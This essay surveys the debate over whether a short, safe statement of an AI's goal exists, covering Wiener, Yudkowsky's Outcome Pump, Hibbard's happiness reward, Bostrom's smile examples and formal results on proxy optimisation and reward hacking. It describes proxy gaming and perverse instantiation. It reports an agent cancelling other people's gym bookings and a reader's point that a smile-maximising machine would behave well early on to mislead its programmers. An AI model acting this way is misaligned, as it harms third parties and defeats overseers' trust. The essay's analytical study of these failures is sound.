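# Whether Simple Safe Wishes Exist: The Search for Short, Robust Statements of What an AI Should Do

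## What would count as a simple safe wish

A simple safe wish is a short statement of what a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) should do that remains safe when the AI carries it out fully. It can specify an outcome or a way of acting, in ordinary words or in mathematics. Researchers and philosophers have proposed many candidates, from single goals ("make us happy") to instructions to accept correction or to do what people would want on reflection. Critics have usually replied by describing a disaster that would fulfil the wish as worded. The dispute over whether any of these wishes works is partly about evidence and partly about what "simple" and "safe" mean.

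The worry is much older than computers. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and his daughter did. The sorcerer's apprentice enchanted a broom to carry water, did not know the spell to stop it, and nearly drowned. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), applied the apprentice's story and other tales of literal-minded magic to machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that when a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which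 we really desire". Where people can watch and interrupt, a badly worded wish does much less harm, because they can correct it. Some later proposals therefore try to preserve the chance to interrupt instead of perfecting the purpose.

### Optimisers and utility functions

An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions for those that score highest on some measure. The simplest game-playing machines of Wiener's day worked this way. They scored each legal move using numerical weights for pieces won or lost, mobility and other features, then played the highest-scoring move.

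A utility function does the same for outcomes in general, giving every possible outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the optimiser prefers. If action *a* leads to outcome *o(a)*, and *U* is the utility function, the optimiser takes the action for which *U(o(a))* is largest. When it is unsure what an action will lead to, it averages *U* over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average.

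The physicist Max Tegmark has an example that shows what this does to a wish. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, imagines a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and who arrives chased by helicopters and covered in vomit. Suppose that the car's utility function is minus the number of minutes the trip takes, and that its search has turned up five plans (the figures are invented):

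| Plan | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the rush hour to end, then take the motorway | 95 | −95 |
| Side streets, within the speed limit | 52 | −52 |
| Motorway, within the speed limit | 44 | −44 |
| Motorway, 30 km/h above the limit | 36 | −36 |
| Hard shoulder and pavements at full speed, no braking for people | 24 | −24 |

The car takes the last plan. Nobody told it to endanger pedestrians, but the score counts only minutes, so neither an injured pedestrian nor the oddness of the plan affects it. A car that could generate a million plans instead of five would find one that scores at least as well, quite possibly one that the passenger would never have thought to forbid.

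### Names for what goes wrong

Literal interpretation means carrying out a wish as worded, without the unstated conditions that the wisher took for granted. In an example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores (1987), someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. The person cannot find it, then learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) repeat the example in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* to argue that more careful wording will not solve the problem, since nobody can list every caveat and exception. People still understand each other because a competent listener makes a reasonable guess about what the speaker means, or asks.

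Perverse instantiation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats the intention behind it. Unlike literal interpretation, which concerns how a system reads a request, it concerns what the system then does, so it can happen even when the system reads the request in the ordinary way. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The user did want a place in the class, but the problem was a side effect, a change in the world that the request did not ask for.

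In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner points out a weakness in Bostrom's term. People use AI largely because it finds solutions they have not thought of, and they cannot already intend a solution they are still searching for. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game stunned him. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. The designers had not intended that particular move, but it served the goal they did intend. Wolf-Brenner concludes that "unintended" should be distinguished from "unanticipated". That seems right, and it suggests a workable test. A plan is perverse if the wisher would reject it after seeing the plan and its consequences in full, whether or not it was surprising. By this test, the drive along the pavement is perverse and AlphaGo's move is not.

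A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, such as travel time for a good journey. Proxies tend to work until something optimizes hard for them. This is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Wiener's example was a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country needs, the machine may choose a strategy that wins on points even if the country does not survive.

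A patch is a clause added to a wish to rule out one bad way of fulfilling it. "Within the speed limit" is a patch on the airport wish. It works when there are only five plans on the list, because the car then takes the motorway at a legal speed. With a longer list, the car might find a route along the tram tracks and through a pedestrian precinct at the legal speed, and the passenger would need another patch. This endless need for patches is central to AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that no short wish is safe with a powerful genie.

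### Three senses of "simple"

People who disagree about whether simple wishes exist often measure simplicity differently. The everyday measure is the number of words. "Help her" is simple by that measure, but the listener has to work out what helping means in each situation. A passer-by who hears it at the foot of a staircase, where a woman is struggling with a pram, knows to take the other end. In an exam hall, the same words probably don't mean giving her the answers. At a hospital bedside, the doctors, the relatives and the woman herself may disagree about what would help.

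A stricter measure counts everything that the listener brings. The description length of a thing is the amount of information it takes to state it in full. The formal version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the thing:

*K(x)* = the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* on a fixed computer.

A string of a million zeros has a low *K*, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a *K* of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. The wish "help her" is only two words long, but it is long by this standard, because stating it in full would take a program that scores any possible outcome by how well it helped her. The program would have to specify which woman is meant, what counts as help, whether her consent matters, how to weigh her comfort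 today against her health next year, and how much harm to strangers is too much.

Nobody knows how long a program would have to be to capture all the judgements a person would make. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky argues that its length is finite, because a brain is not infinitely complicated, but not necessarily short. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so his claim rests on the variety of things people care about rather than a measurement. A short formal description would not by itself make a wish safe. The rules of Go fit on a page, but Tegmark argues that a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) whose only goal was to play Go as well as possible would rearrange the Solar System into a computer.

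The third measure is how much must be added when a system already has a learned model of human concepts. This is written *K(x | m)*, the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given the model *m*. A large language model has learned a lot from its training text about how people use the word "help". For such a system two words might be nearly enough, just as a street address is enough for someone who has the map. So a wish can be long by the second measure and short by the third.

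*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks in which the request looked easy but the user had unstated expectations. One request was to delete old documents to free up space, where the user obviously did not mean active projects or files without a backup. The models could discover such facts by looking around the simulated device before acting. A model passed a task only if it met every requirement on a fixed checklist. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the tasks.

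Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, who work at the data-labelling company Labelbox, kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely, so the 48.3% figure describes performance on tasks picked for difficulty, not on ordinary requests. Developers have also released stronger models since. Still, *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), another benchmark of everyday tasks, found that inferring implicit conditions was generally the weakest capability of the agents it covered. Schneier and Raghavan go further and claim that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. The test results do not support that claim, because at least one leading model met every hidden requirement in each of the 205 tasks. But the models were not reliable, and a powerful system acting on a two-word wish would need to be very reliable.

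### What "safe" has to mean

A wish is safe only if the results stay acceptable when a system far more capable than any yet tested pursues it. Acceptable results can be imperfect, such as reaching the airport ten minutes late or by a dull route, but the system's capability makes even this modest standard hard to meet. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) define intelligence as optimisation power, the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. A system can be intelligent in this sense without modesty, honesty or common sense. They picture a "Golem Genie" that enforces whatever principles it receives throughout the universe. They consider it dangerous because it has the power to use methods that no human would expect and also recognises only precise specifications.

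A wish does not count as safe if it works only because the system is too weak to find the bad plan. The five-plan car would have been harmless if it could not leave the motorway or exceed the limit, but its instruction would have been no safer. This standard is stricter than most present uses require. A request that fails it can still work well for a booking agent whose owner checks each purchase. The standard fits the situation in Wiener's condition, where no one can intervene in time.

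Safety in this sense is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. "Do nothing" is short by every measure and holds up under any amount of optimisation power, but it is worthless. Schneier and Raghavan noted the same problem when they proposed measuring how far an agent's conduct departs from what its user meant, since a model could earn a perfect score by stalling, refusing, or asking the user endless questions. A safe wish must therefore also leave the machine able to do something useful. Usefulness is a matter of degree, and a proposal that gives up most of a machine's value for safety may lose out to a riskier design that people prefer to build.

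### Choosing a wish and instilling it

Finding the right wish is a separate problem from getting an AI to pursue it. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing in a utility function, and the finished system may pursue something other than what they had in mind. Tegmark divides the work into three problems: making an AI learn human goals, making it adopt them, and making it retain them as it grows more capable. Learning goals does not guarantee adopting them. Tegmark notes that most people know quite well what their least favourite politicians want, but do not want it themselves. In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky clarified that his argument concerns how much has to go into what an AI values, and that he never claimed a superintelligence would be unable to understand or predict human wishes.

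The two kinds of failure can look identical from the outside. A self-driving car that runs over a pedestrian may have been given a wish that mentioned only travel time, or it may have been given a wish that protected pedestrians but training that failed to make it act on that wish. Only the first case counts against the wish. The fair way to judge a wording is to suppose that the system has exactly that goal, work out what would follow, and then ask separately whether anyone could train a system to have it. The second question still matters when choosing between wishes, since some goals may be easier to instil than others.

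### Four questions for any proposal

Proposed wishes differ so much in form that comparing them by their wording is of little use. Four questions apply to all of them.

1. What does the wish itself contain? For the airport trip it is a destination and a quantity to minimise. For other proposals it may be a formula, a list of limits, or a procedure for finding out what people want.

2. Who or what supplies the rest? It may be the wisher, a programmer, a group of overseers, or a model trained on human text. There may also be less to supply than the wisher thinks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned in a 1984 passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote that people do not carry well-defined wishes which merely need clearer expression: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous."

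3. What would the strongest optimiser do with it? The answer has to cover plans that the wisher would never think of, which is why a defence of the form "no sensible machine would do that" settles nothing until someone shows where the good sense comes from.

4. Does the wish remain useful? Enough patches can stop the car from harming anyone by keeping it in the garage, and the passenger still has a plane to catch.

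## "Get my mother out of the building": the argument that no short wish is safe

Yudkowsky made his case against short wishes in 2007 with a story about the Outcome Pump, a wish-granting machine that has no mind. A man in a wheelchair can't go into a burning building to rescue his elderly mother, but he has an Outcome Pump in his pocket.

The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user sets it to reset until a coin lands heads and then tosses the coin, he sees heads. He can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. Suppose the pump resets 99% of futures where the coin lands heads and 1% of those where it lands tails. One in 100 heads survives, against 99 in 100 tails, so odds that started at 1:1 become 99:1 in favour of tails. Yudkowsky calls the rule that sets these probabilities the future function. It acts as a utility function,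 since the pump tends to produce the outcomes with the lowest reset probability. If the user asks for something too unlikely, the pump breaks down before it happens.

The pump doesn't accept English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software. The man holds up a photograph of his mother's head and shoulders, and the software picks out the rest of her body. He then sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building, and presses Enter. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her broken body high into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the building's centre.

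The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and every future function assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it. The man reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and crushes him before he can press it. The safeguard fails because the function penalises pressing the button, which is only a proxy for regret. A future in which he would regret the wish but can't reach the button scores as well as one in which he is content.

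Because the pump has no mind, the result can't be due to malice or misunderstanding. Yudkowsky argues that the wish sounds safer than it is because people never consider the plans they would hate. A passer-by might refuse to help, but he would not think of blowing up the building. Some early biologists made a similar mistake when they predicted that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. Laboratory experiments that imposed this selection produced cannibalism instead.

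### Patching the wish

Suppose the man adds a patch that resets almost every future in which the building's materials are scattered over a large volume. His mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

The Open-Source Wish Project was a collective attempt to write wishes without loopholes. Version 1.1 of its wish for immortality specified how fast the wisher's body should heal and how many days of serious illness it allowed (ten in a row, or fifteen in a year). Yudkowsky imagines what the project would have written for the fire. His version defines "mother" as the woman who gave birth to the wisher and shares half his genes, and the building as the nearest one on fire. It then rules out exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting until a rescue worker can carry out the body, before ending in an ellipsis.

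Yudkowsky points out that these are poor patches because they forbid particular events, while the man cares about the consequence. The man rejects blowing up the building because he foresees that his mother would die; nobody's brain stores the sentence "blowing up the building is a bad idea". A better patch would require her to be alive and unhurt. This one clause would exclude the explosion and the fall, along with two other methods Yudkowsky mentions: detonating a nuclear weapon and, for a more powerful genie, flinging her out of the Solar System.

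He replies that the man wants more than that. The man would rather a firefighter led her out than a purple monster seized her, and he would not want her stranded alone on a desert island. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but perhaps not the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue.

Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds: those to whom it is safe to say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. He puts the Outcome Pump in the second group. One reader of his essay objected that this leaves out genies that are nearly safe, such as one that adopts the moral code of a random living person before it acts. That genie wouldn't share all of the wisher's values, but it would almost certainly not blow up the building.

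### The argument step by step

The essay does not number its premises, but they come to roughly this:

1. A powerful genie can fulfil a wish in far more ways than the wisher can imagine.
2. Only what the wish scores affects which way it takes, so the wisher can lose anything that the wish doesn't mention.
3. Forbidding bad plans one at a time doesn't solve this, because there are too many of them.
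4. Mentioning only the relevant values doesn't solve it either, because nobody can predict which values the genie's plan will affect.
5. A person's values are numerous and don't reduce to one or two simple ones, so a full description of them is finite but long.
6. Therefore, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The first four premises depend on how much the genie can do. If it has only a handful of options, as the car with five plans did, its owner can check them all in advance and rule out the bad ones. None of the four needs an unlimited optimiser, though, since even a fairly weak one could easily blow up a gas main. Greater power mainly makes it harder to list the bad plans and to guess which values they will affect. The fifth premise is about people, so its truth doesn't depend on the genie.

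### A pump that favours likely paths

Some readers have objected that even the Outcome Pump would be fairly safe with a more modest wish. The pump discards futures rather than searching for the best plan, and the futures that remain keep their original proportions, adjusted for their reset probabilities. If the man asked only for his mother to be outside, she would most likely get out in one of the ordinary ways people leave burning buildings.

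The invented figures below show how much the outcome depends on the future function. In both versions, the pump resets every future in which the mother is still inside the building. Under the modest wish, all the other futures are equally likely to avoid a reset. Under the distance wish, every extra ten metres makes a future ten times as likely to avoid one.

| How she gets out | Chance without the pump | Distance from centre | Chance with the modest wish | Chance with the distance wish |
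|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters carry her | 10% | 30 m | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| She falls from a window | 1% | 20 m | 9.1% | 0.001% |
| The gas main explodes | 0.001% | 100 m | 0.01% | 99.9% |

With the modest wish, firefighters rescue her about ten times in eleven. She falls the rest of the time, but only because falls were already a tenth as common as rescues. With the distance wish, a one-in-100,000 event becomes almost certain. The objection is therefore right that the disaster in the story comes from asking for as much distance as possible.

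But the modest wish is safe only because most ordinary futures are harmless, and the pump gets that information from how often different things happen, not from the wish. Defenders of the essay reply that these frequencies may differ from the ones a person has in mind. If the pump worked by making the smallest physical disturbance that met the condition, it might corrupt the scanner, or disturb the mother's brain so that she jumped. An AI that compares plans by their scores doesn't use any such frequencies unless someone builds them in.

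Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed reversing the regret button, so that the pump resets time unless a satisfied user enters a long password. This rules out the explosion, the fall and the beam, because the man wouldn't enter the password if he were grieving or dead. The wish is short because it uses the man's judgement without describing it. The reader admitted that the pump might rewire the man's brain so that he hated his mother, but thought this far less likely than a proper rescue.

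The more serious weakness is that the man can judge only the consequences he knows about when he enters the password. In a different exchange, a reader imagined a dam bursting upriver. The flood puts out the fire and carries the mother away, possibly alive, but destroys a town ten miles downstream. The man might well enter the password before he heard about the town.

### What happens to the goods a wish leaves out

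Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of the premise that the wisher can lose anything the wish doesn't mention. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go. Each attribute has a minimum value.

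Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could raise the score by giving up a little of it and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

For example, suppose a household has 30 units of resources to divide between food, warmth and quiet, and starts with 5 units of each and 15 unspent. The true value of a division is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only food and warmth.

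| Food, warmth, quiet | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 3.22 | 4.83 |
| 12.5, 12.5, 5 | 5.05 | 6.66 |
| 14, 14, 2 | 5.28 | 5.97 |
| 14.9, 14.9, 0.2 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

At first the robot spends the idle resources and both values rise, so an observer who stopped watching at the second row would think the proxy was working well. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by taking resources from quiet. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains 0.12 while the household loses 2.18. Once quiet drops below about 0.58 units, the household is worse off than it was at the start. As quiet approaches zero, the true value falls without limit while the proxy rises towards 5.42.

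Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions for the collapse. The first is that, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum value. When both hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces the person's utility to any chosen level for which that minimum is low enough.

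Changing the household example shows what each condition does. If quiet can't fall below 2 units, the robot stops at the third row, and the household is still better off than at the start. If the true value is the sum of the three amounts, it rises from 15 to 30 and stays there, because each unit of quiet the household loses becomes a unit of food or warmth worth the same.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the compactness condition. Most things that people value have diminishing returns, and some of them, such as health, can fall very low. The conditions therefore seem realistic, at least for a robot with wide powers.

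### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is impossible for an improvement on a proxy to make things worse. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If *J(π)* is the total reward that policy *π* earns on average, a proxy is hackable when there are two policies *π* and *π′* such that

*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(*π*) > *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(*π′*) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(*π*) < *J*<sub>true</sub>(*π′*).

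In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner asks only for a clean attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but gives the owner one clean room instead of two. If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. The wish still leaves out the kitchen, but a choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less to the owner.

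This safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Suppose that one policy cleans only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the attic policy 0.5 and the kitchen policy 0, but the attic policy is worth 0.5 to the owner and the kitchen policy is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards values every policy equally. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

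The result is different for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a list always has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition that their proof had used without stating it. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a single line. If they do, there may be no such proxy.

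Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable when judged against a person's broad values, so designers must encode those values or risk hacking. This is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it depends on a very strict definition of "hackable", as they acknowledge. With randomness allowed, the proxy for the attic and bedroom counts as hackable, even though a robot that maximises it cleans both rooms and does no harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable only if maximising it gives a worse true result than some reference policy. Under that definition, the proxy is acceptable whenever the reference policy cleans two rooms or fewer.

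Neither theorem shows that the omitted goods are hard to name. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person can't list everything that matters, but in the household example, adding the single word "quiet" to the wish solves the problem. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires the proxy to match the true ranking, but that ranking can be simple, as in the three-room example, where "clean every room" is enough.

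### Whether human values have a short description

The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that human values take a long time to describe. Yudkowsky supports it with about a dozen hard questions. Is it worth rescuing the mother if a beam has crushed her foot, or if only her head survives? Is a frozen head a person? How much is a chimpanzee worth? It is hard to see one principle that would answer them all. But a dozen yes-or-no answers contain at most a dozen bits of information. Whether the premise holds depends on how many more such questions there are, and whether a few principles would settle most of them.

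One of Yudkowsky's own comparisons suggests that a short safe wish might exist. He likens patching a wish to programming a calculator by adding one fact at a time (fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one). That list never ends, yet a program for addition takes only a few lines. Needing endless patches shows, as he argues, that this is a bad way to write the wish down, but not that no short way exists. To rule one out, he also needs to claim that human values have no equivalent of the rule for addition. The essay asserts this when it denies that they reduce to happiness or reproductive fitness, but ruling out two candidates leaves many others. Philosophers have proposed compact theories of the good for more than two thousand years without agreeing on one, which is some evidence for his view but doesn't establish how long a description of human values would be.

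Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a formal lower bound. In their model, a designer sends a message about which outcomes are good, and a highly capable agent builds a proxy from it and maximises that proxy. They count the result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which they set no higher than the value of letting an uninformed system act. Their example of an uninformed system is an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. To stay above the threshold, the message must satisfy

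message length in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures how far the threshold lies above what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary goal, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* corresponds to Yudkowsky's premise that nobody can predict which values will matter. The designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the message has to identify enough good ones that at least one will be reachable.

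The size of the bound depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose that *p* is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and the figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the message needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an AI that maintains a company's software, supposing that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer would have to specify millions or billions of them. But the bound depends on how much information it takes to pick out some good outcome, not to describe one in full, so the terabyte figure fits only if good outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. If one outcome in a hundred were good, picking one out would take fewer than seven bits.

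The theorem also assumes that different outcomes have independent values. Knowing that an explosion that kills the mother is bad would then give no information about whether a slightly larger explosion is bad. Under that assumption, a list of values cannot be shortened, so the theorem assumes the point that Yudkowsky's examples leave open. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups that share a value. They argue that the bound would still be enormous, because a group might be no easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

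That seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable rescuer can seldom guarantee one exact sequence of events, but can often guarantee some outcome in which the mother is alive and unhurt. For a group like that, *p* is close to 1, so the factor 1/*p* has almost no effect. The minimum length of a safe wish therefore depends on how far human judgements fall into broad groups that a short message can identify, which the model doesn't establish.

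Marklund and colleagues also prove a result that favours short wishes. However short the message, some proxy does better than the uninformed system if the agent optimises weakly enough and the designer's equally good uninformed choices would sometimes turn out differently. This fits Yudkowsky's exception for genies that are not very powerful.

### From a long morality to a long wish

Even if a full description of human values is long, a safe wish need not contain all of it. The man has to rank the dog, the murderer and the Bach fugue to get the best possible rescue, but a safe wish only has to produce an acceptable one. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a genie choosing between a 200-year life with a 20% chance of a painful death and a 201-year life with a 21% chance. The genie might well guess wrong, but the wisher would barely mind. Mistakes about close calls usually do little harm,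 and the serious ones, such as granting long life by turning the wisher into a fungal colony, are easy to recognise. There are exceptions, however. For example, people disagree about whether a frozen head is a person, and a mistake either way could be serious.

A wish can also refer to someone's judgement without describing it, as the password does. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that "do what I should wish for" is safe with the right genie. His conclusion is most convincing when the wisher has to spell out the desired outcome to a powerful device that has no judgement of its own.

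Another reader doubted that an entire human morality would be enough. People's sense of taste used to guide them towards healthy food, but it became unreliable once manufacturers could search a much larger range of products. Moral judgement may likewise pick out good outcomes only from the limited range people have faced so far. A genie that shared all of the wisher's standards but searched far more widely could find outcomes that met them all yet lacked something valuable that nobody had ever needed to ask for.

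## "Make us happy": naming one good thing as the goal

The man with the Outcome Pump asked for distance, which nobody values for its own sake. A better wish might name something people do value for itself, and happiness is an obvious candidate. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a version of this wish in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would fail because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead, meaning built-in values that reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. The main emotion would be unconditional love for all humans.

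Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the finished recogniser into a much more intelligent machine, where it would give positive reward when people are happy and negative reward when they are unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions as values.

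Hibbard himself saw that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since removing the lowest scores raises the average. He wanted it to behave more like a mother, who values each child and puts her effort where a child needs it. He also suggested adding measures such as health and wealth, but the core of the reward was still how happy people looked and sounded.

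### Tiny smiling faces

In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with this reward would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in an email to several mailing lists. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and that this recogniser would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. He also complained that Yudkowsky had ignored his newer proposals.

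Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), replied that telling two things apart is easier than knowing which of them counts as a smile. He illustrated this with a story about an army neural network that learned to detect camouflaged tanks. It trained on 100 photographs and then classified another 100 correctly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source and warns that the story may not be true. (In the version that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, the tanks appear on the sunny day.)

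Any set of examples fits many different concepts. For instance, there are 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels. A concept labels each image "yes" or "no", so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible concepts. A learner that has seen the correct labels for ten images can rule out all but 64 concepts. For any image it hasn't seen, 32 of those concepts give "yes" and 32 give "no". The examples alone can't determine which concept is right, so the learner has to favour some concepts from the start, a preference researchers call its inductive bias. Yudkowsky does the same calculation for images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2<sup>65,536</sup> such images, and the number of possible concepts is 2 to the power of that number.

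A machine trained on smiles, frowns, cats and boats could learn a concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley-faces. Yudkowsky argues that Hibbard finds this absurd because Hibbard knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. What counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the sorting, which the training labels don't include.

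This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because counting the possible concepts shows only that a machine needs an inductive bias like ours, not that it would be hard to give it one. Every learner has some inductive bias, including a child who learns what a smile is from a limited number of faces.

Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the recogniser agrees with Hibbard about every human facial expression. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the wish seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". A more accurate recogniser wouldn't help, because the reward is for smiles and the machine would not be mistaken about what it was making. One reader of the post added that a machine trying to maximise smiles would gain almost nothing from its programmers' own smiles,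 and would behave well early on mainly to mislead them. Good behaviour during testing would therefore be poor evidence that the wish was safe.

### Hibbard's revisions

Hibbard's newer proposal, from 2004, replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning. One process learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and the humans it currently recognises reward it by agreeing with its judgements. A second process learns how to act, with human happiness as its reward. This keeps the recogniser from going out of date as the world changes. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could mass-produce things it counts as programmers and have them agree that hydrogen atoms are happy, since the atoms are easy to make.

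Hibbard later accepted much of the criticism. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that his original proposal might lead an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness. His repair is to have people judge a future by the values they hold now. The machine first learns a detailed model of the world, including everyone in it, without acting. It then shows each possible future to the modelled people and asks them to rate it between 0 and 1:

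score of a future = the average, over everyone alive now, of the rating that each person's *present* self gives to his or her life in that future.

For example, suppose the machine can either cure a woman's arthritis or operate on her brain so that she adores everything. She would rate her life at 0.8 after the cure and 1 after the brain surgery. A machine that goes by these later ratings operates on her brain. If it asks her beforehand instead, she might rate the cure 0.8 and the surgery 0.02, so it cures the arthritis.

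Hibbard adds two more patches to control who counts in the average. He includes only people who exist at the present moment, so the machine gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Anyone who dies still counts, as a zero, so the machine can't raise the average by killing the dissatisfied, which he had feared it would do in 2001.

Hibbard acknowledges several remaining problems. People's values change, so the machine has to relearn them periodically to avoid running the world on outdated prejudices. A majority might approve of harming a minority, which he tries to limit by giving more weight to improvements in low ratings. The machine also has to be very intrusive to model everyone. Another weakness is that the modelled people explore only a short stretch of each future. Hibbard expects them to notice catastrophes, but a strong optimiser would search for the futures with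 the best ratings, including those whose faults don't show during a short visit.

By 2014, these revisions had also removed happiness as the wish's stated goal, and most of the wish's content came from the judgement of the people consulted.

### Bostrom's three wishes

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a similar series of wishes, which a summary on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, lists in order. Normally, a person smiles because something funny happens and amuses them, a region of the brain sends a signal, and the facial muscles contract.

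The first wish is "make us smile". The programmers imagine the AI telling jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. This fulfils the wish better than jokes, which take effort and have only a brief effect.

The programmers then change the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". This rules out the paralysis, but the AI can still stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles, and the people smiling may be as miserable as before. The patch forbids interference with only the last step in the process that produces a smile, so the AI can interfere with any earlier step.

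"Make us happy" is a much better repair, because it replaces the proxy, smiling, with the happiness it was supposed to indicate. A forced smile on a miserable person no longer counts. But the AI could satisfy this wish by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and keeping them in a permanent "bliss loop". The wish specifies how people should feel, but not what should cause the feeling or what the rest of their lives should be like, including their friendships, their work and whether they know what is happening to them.

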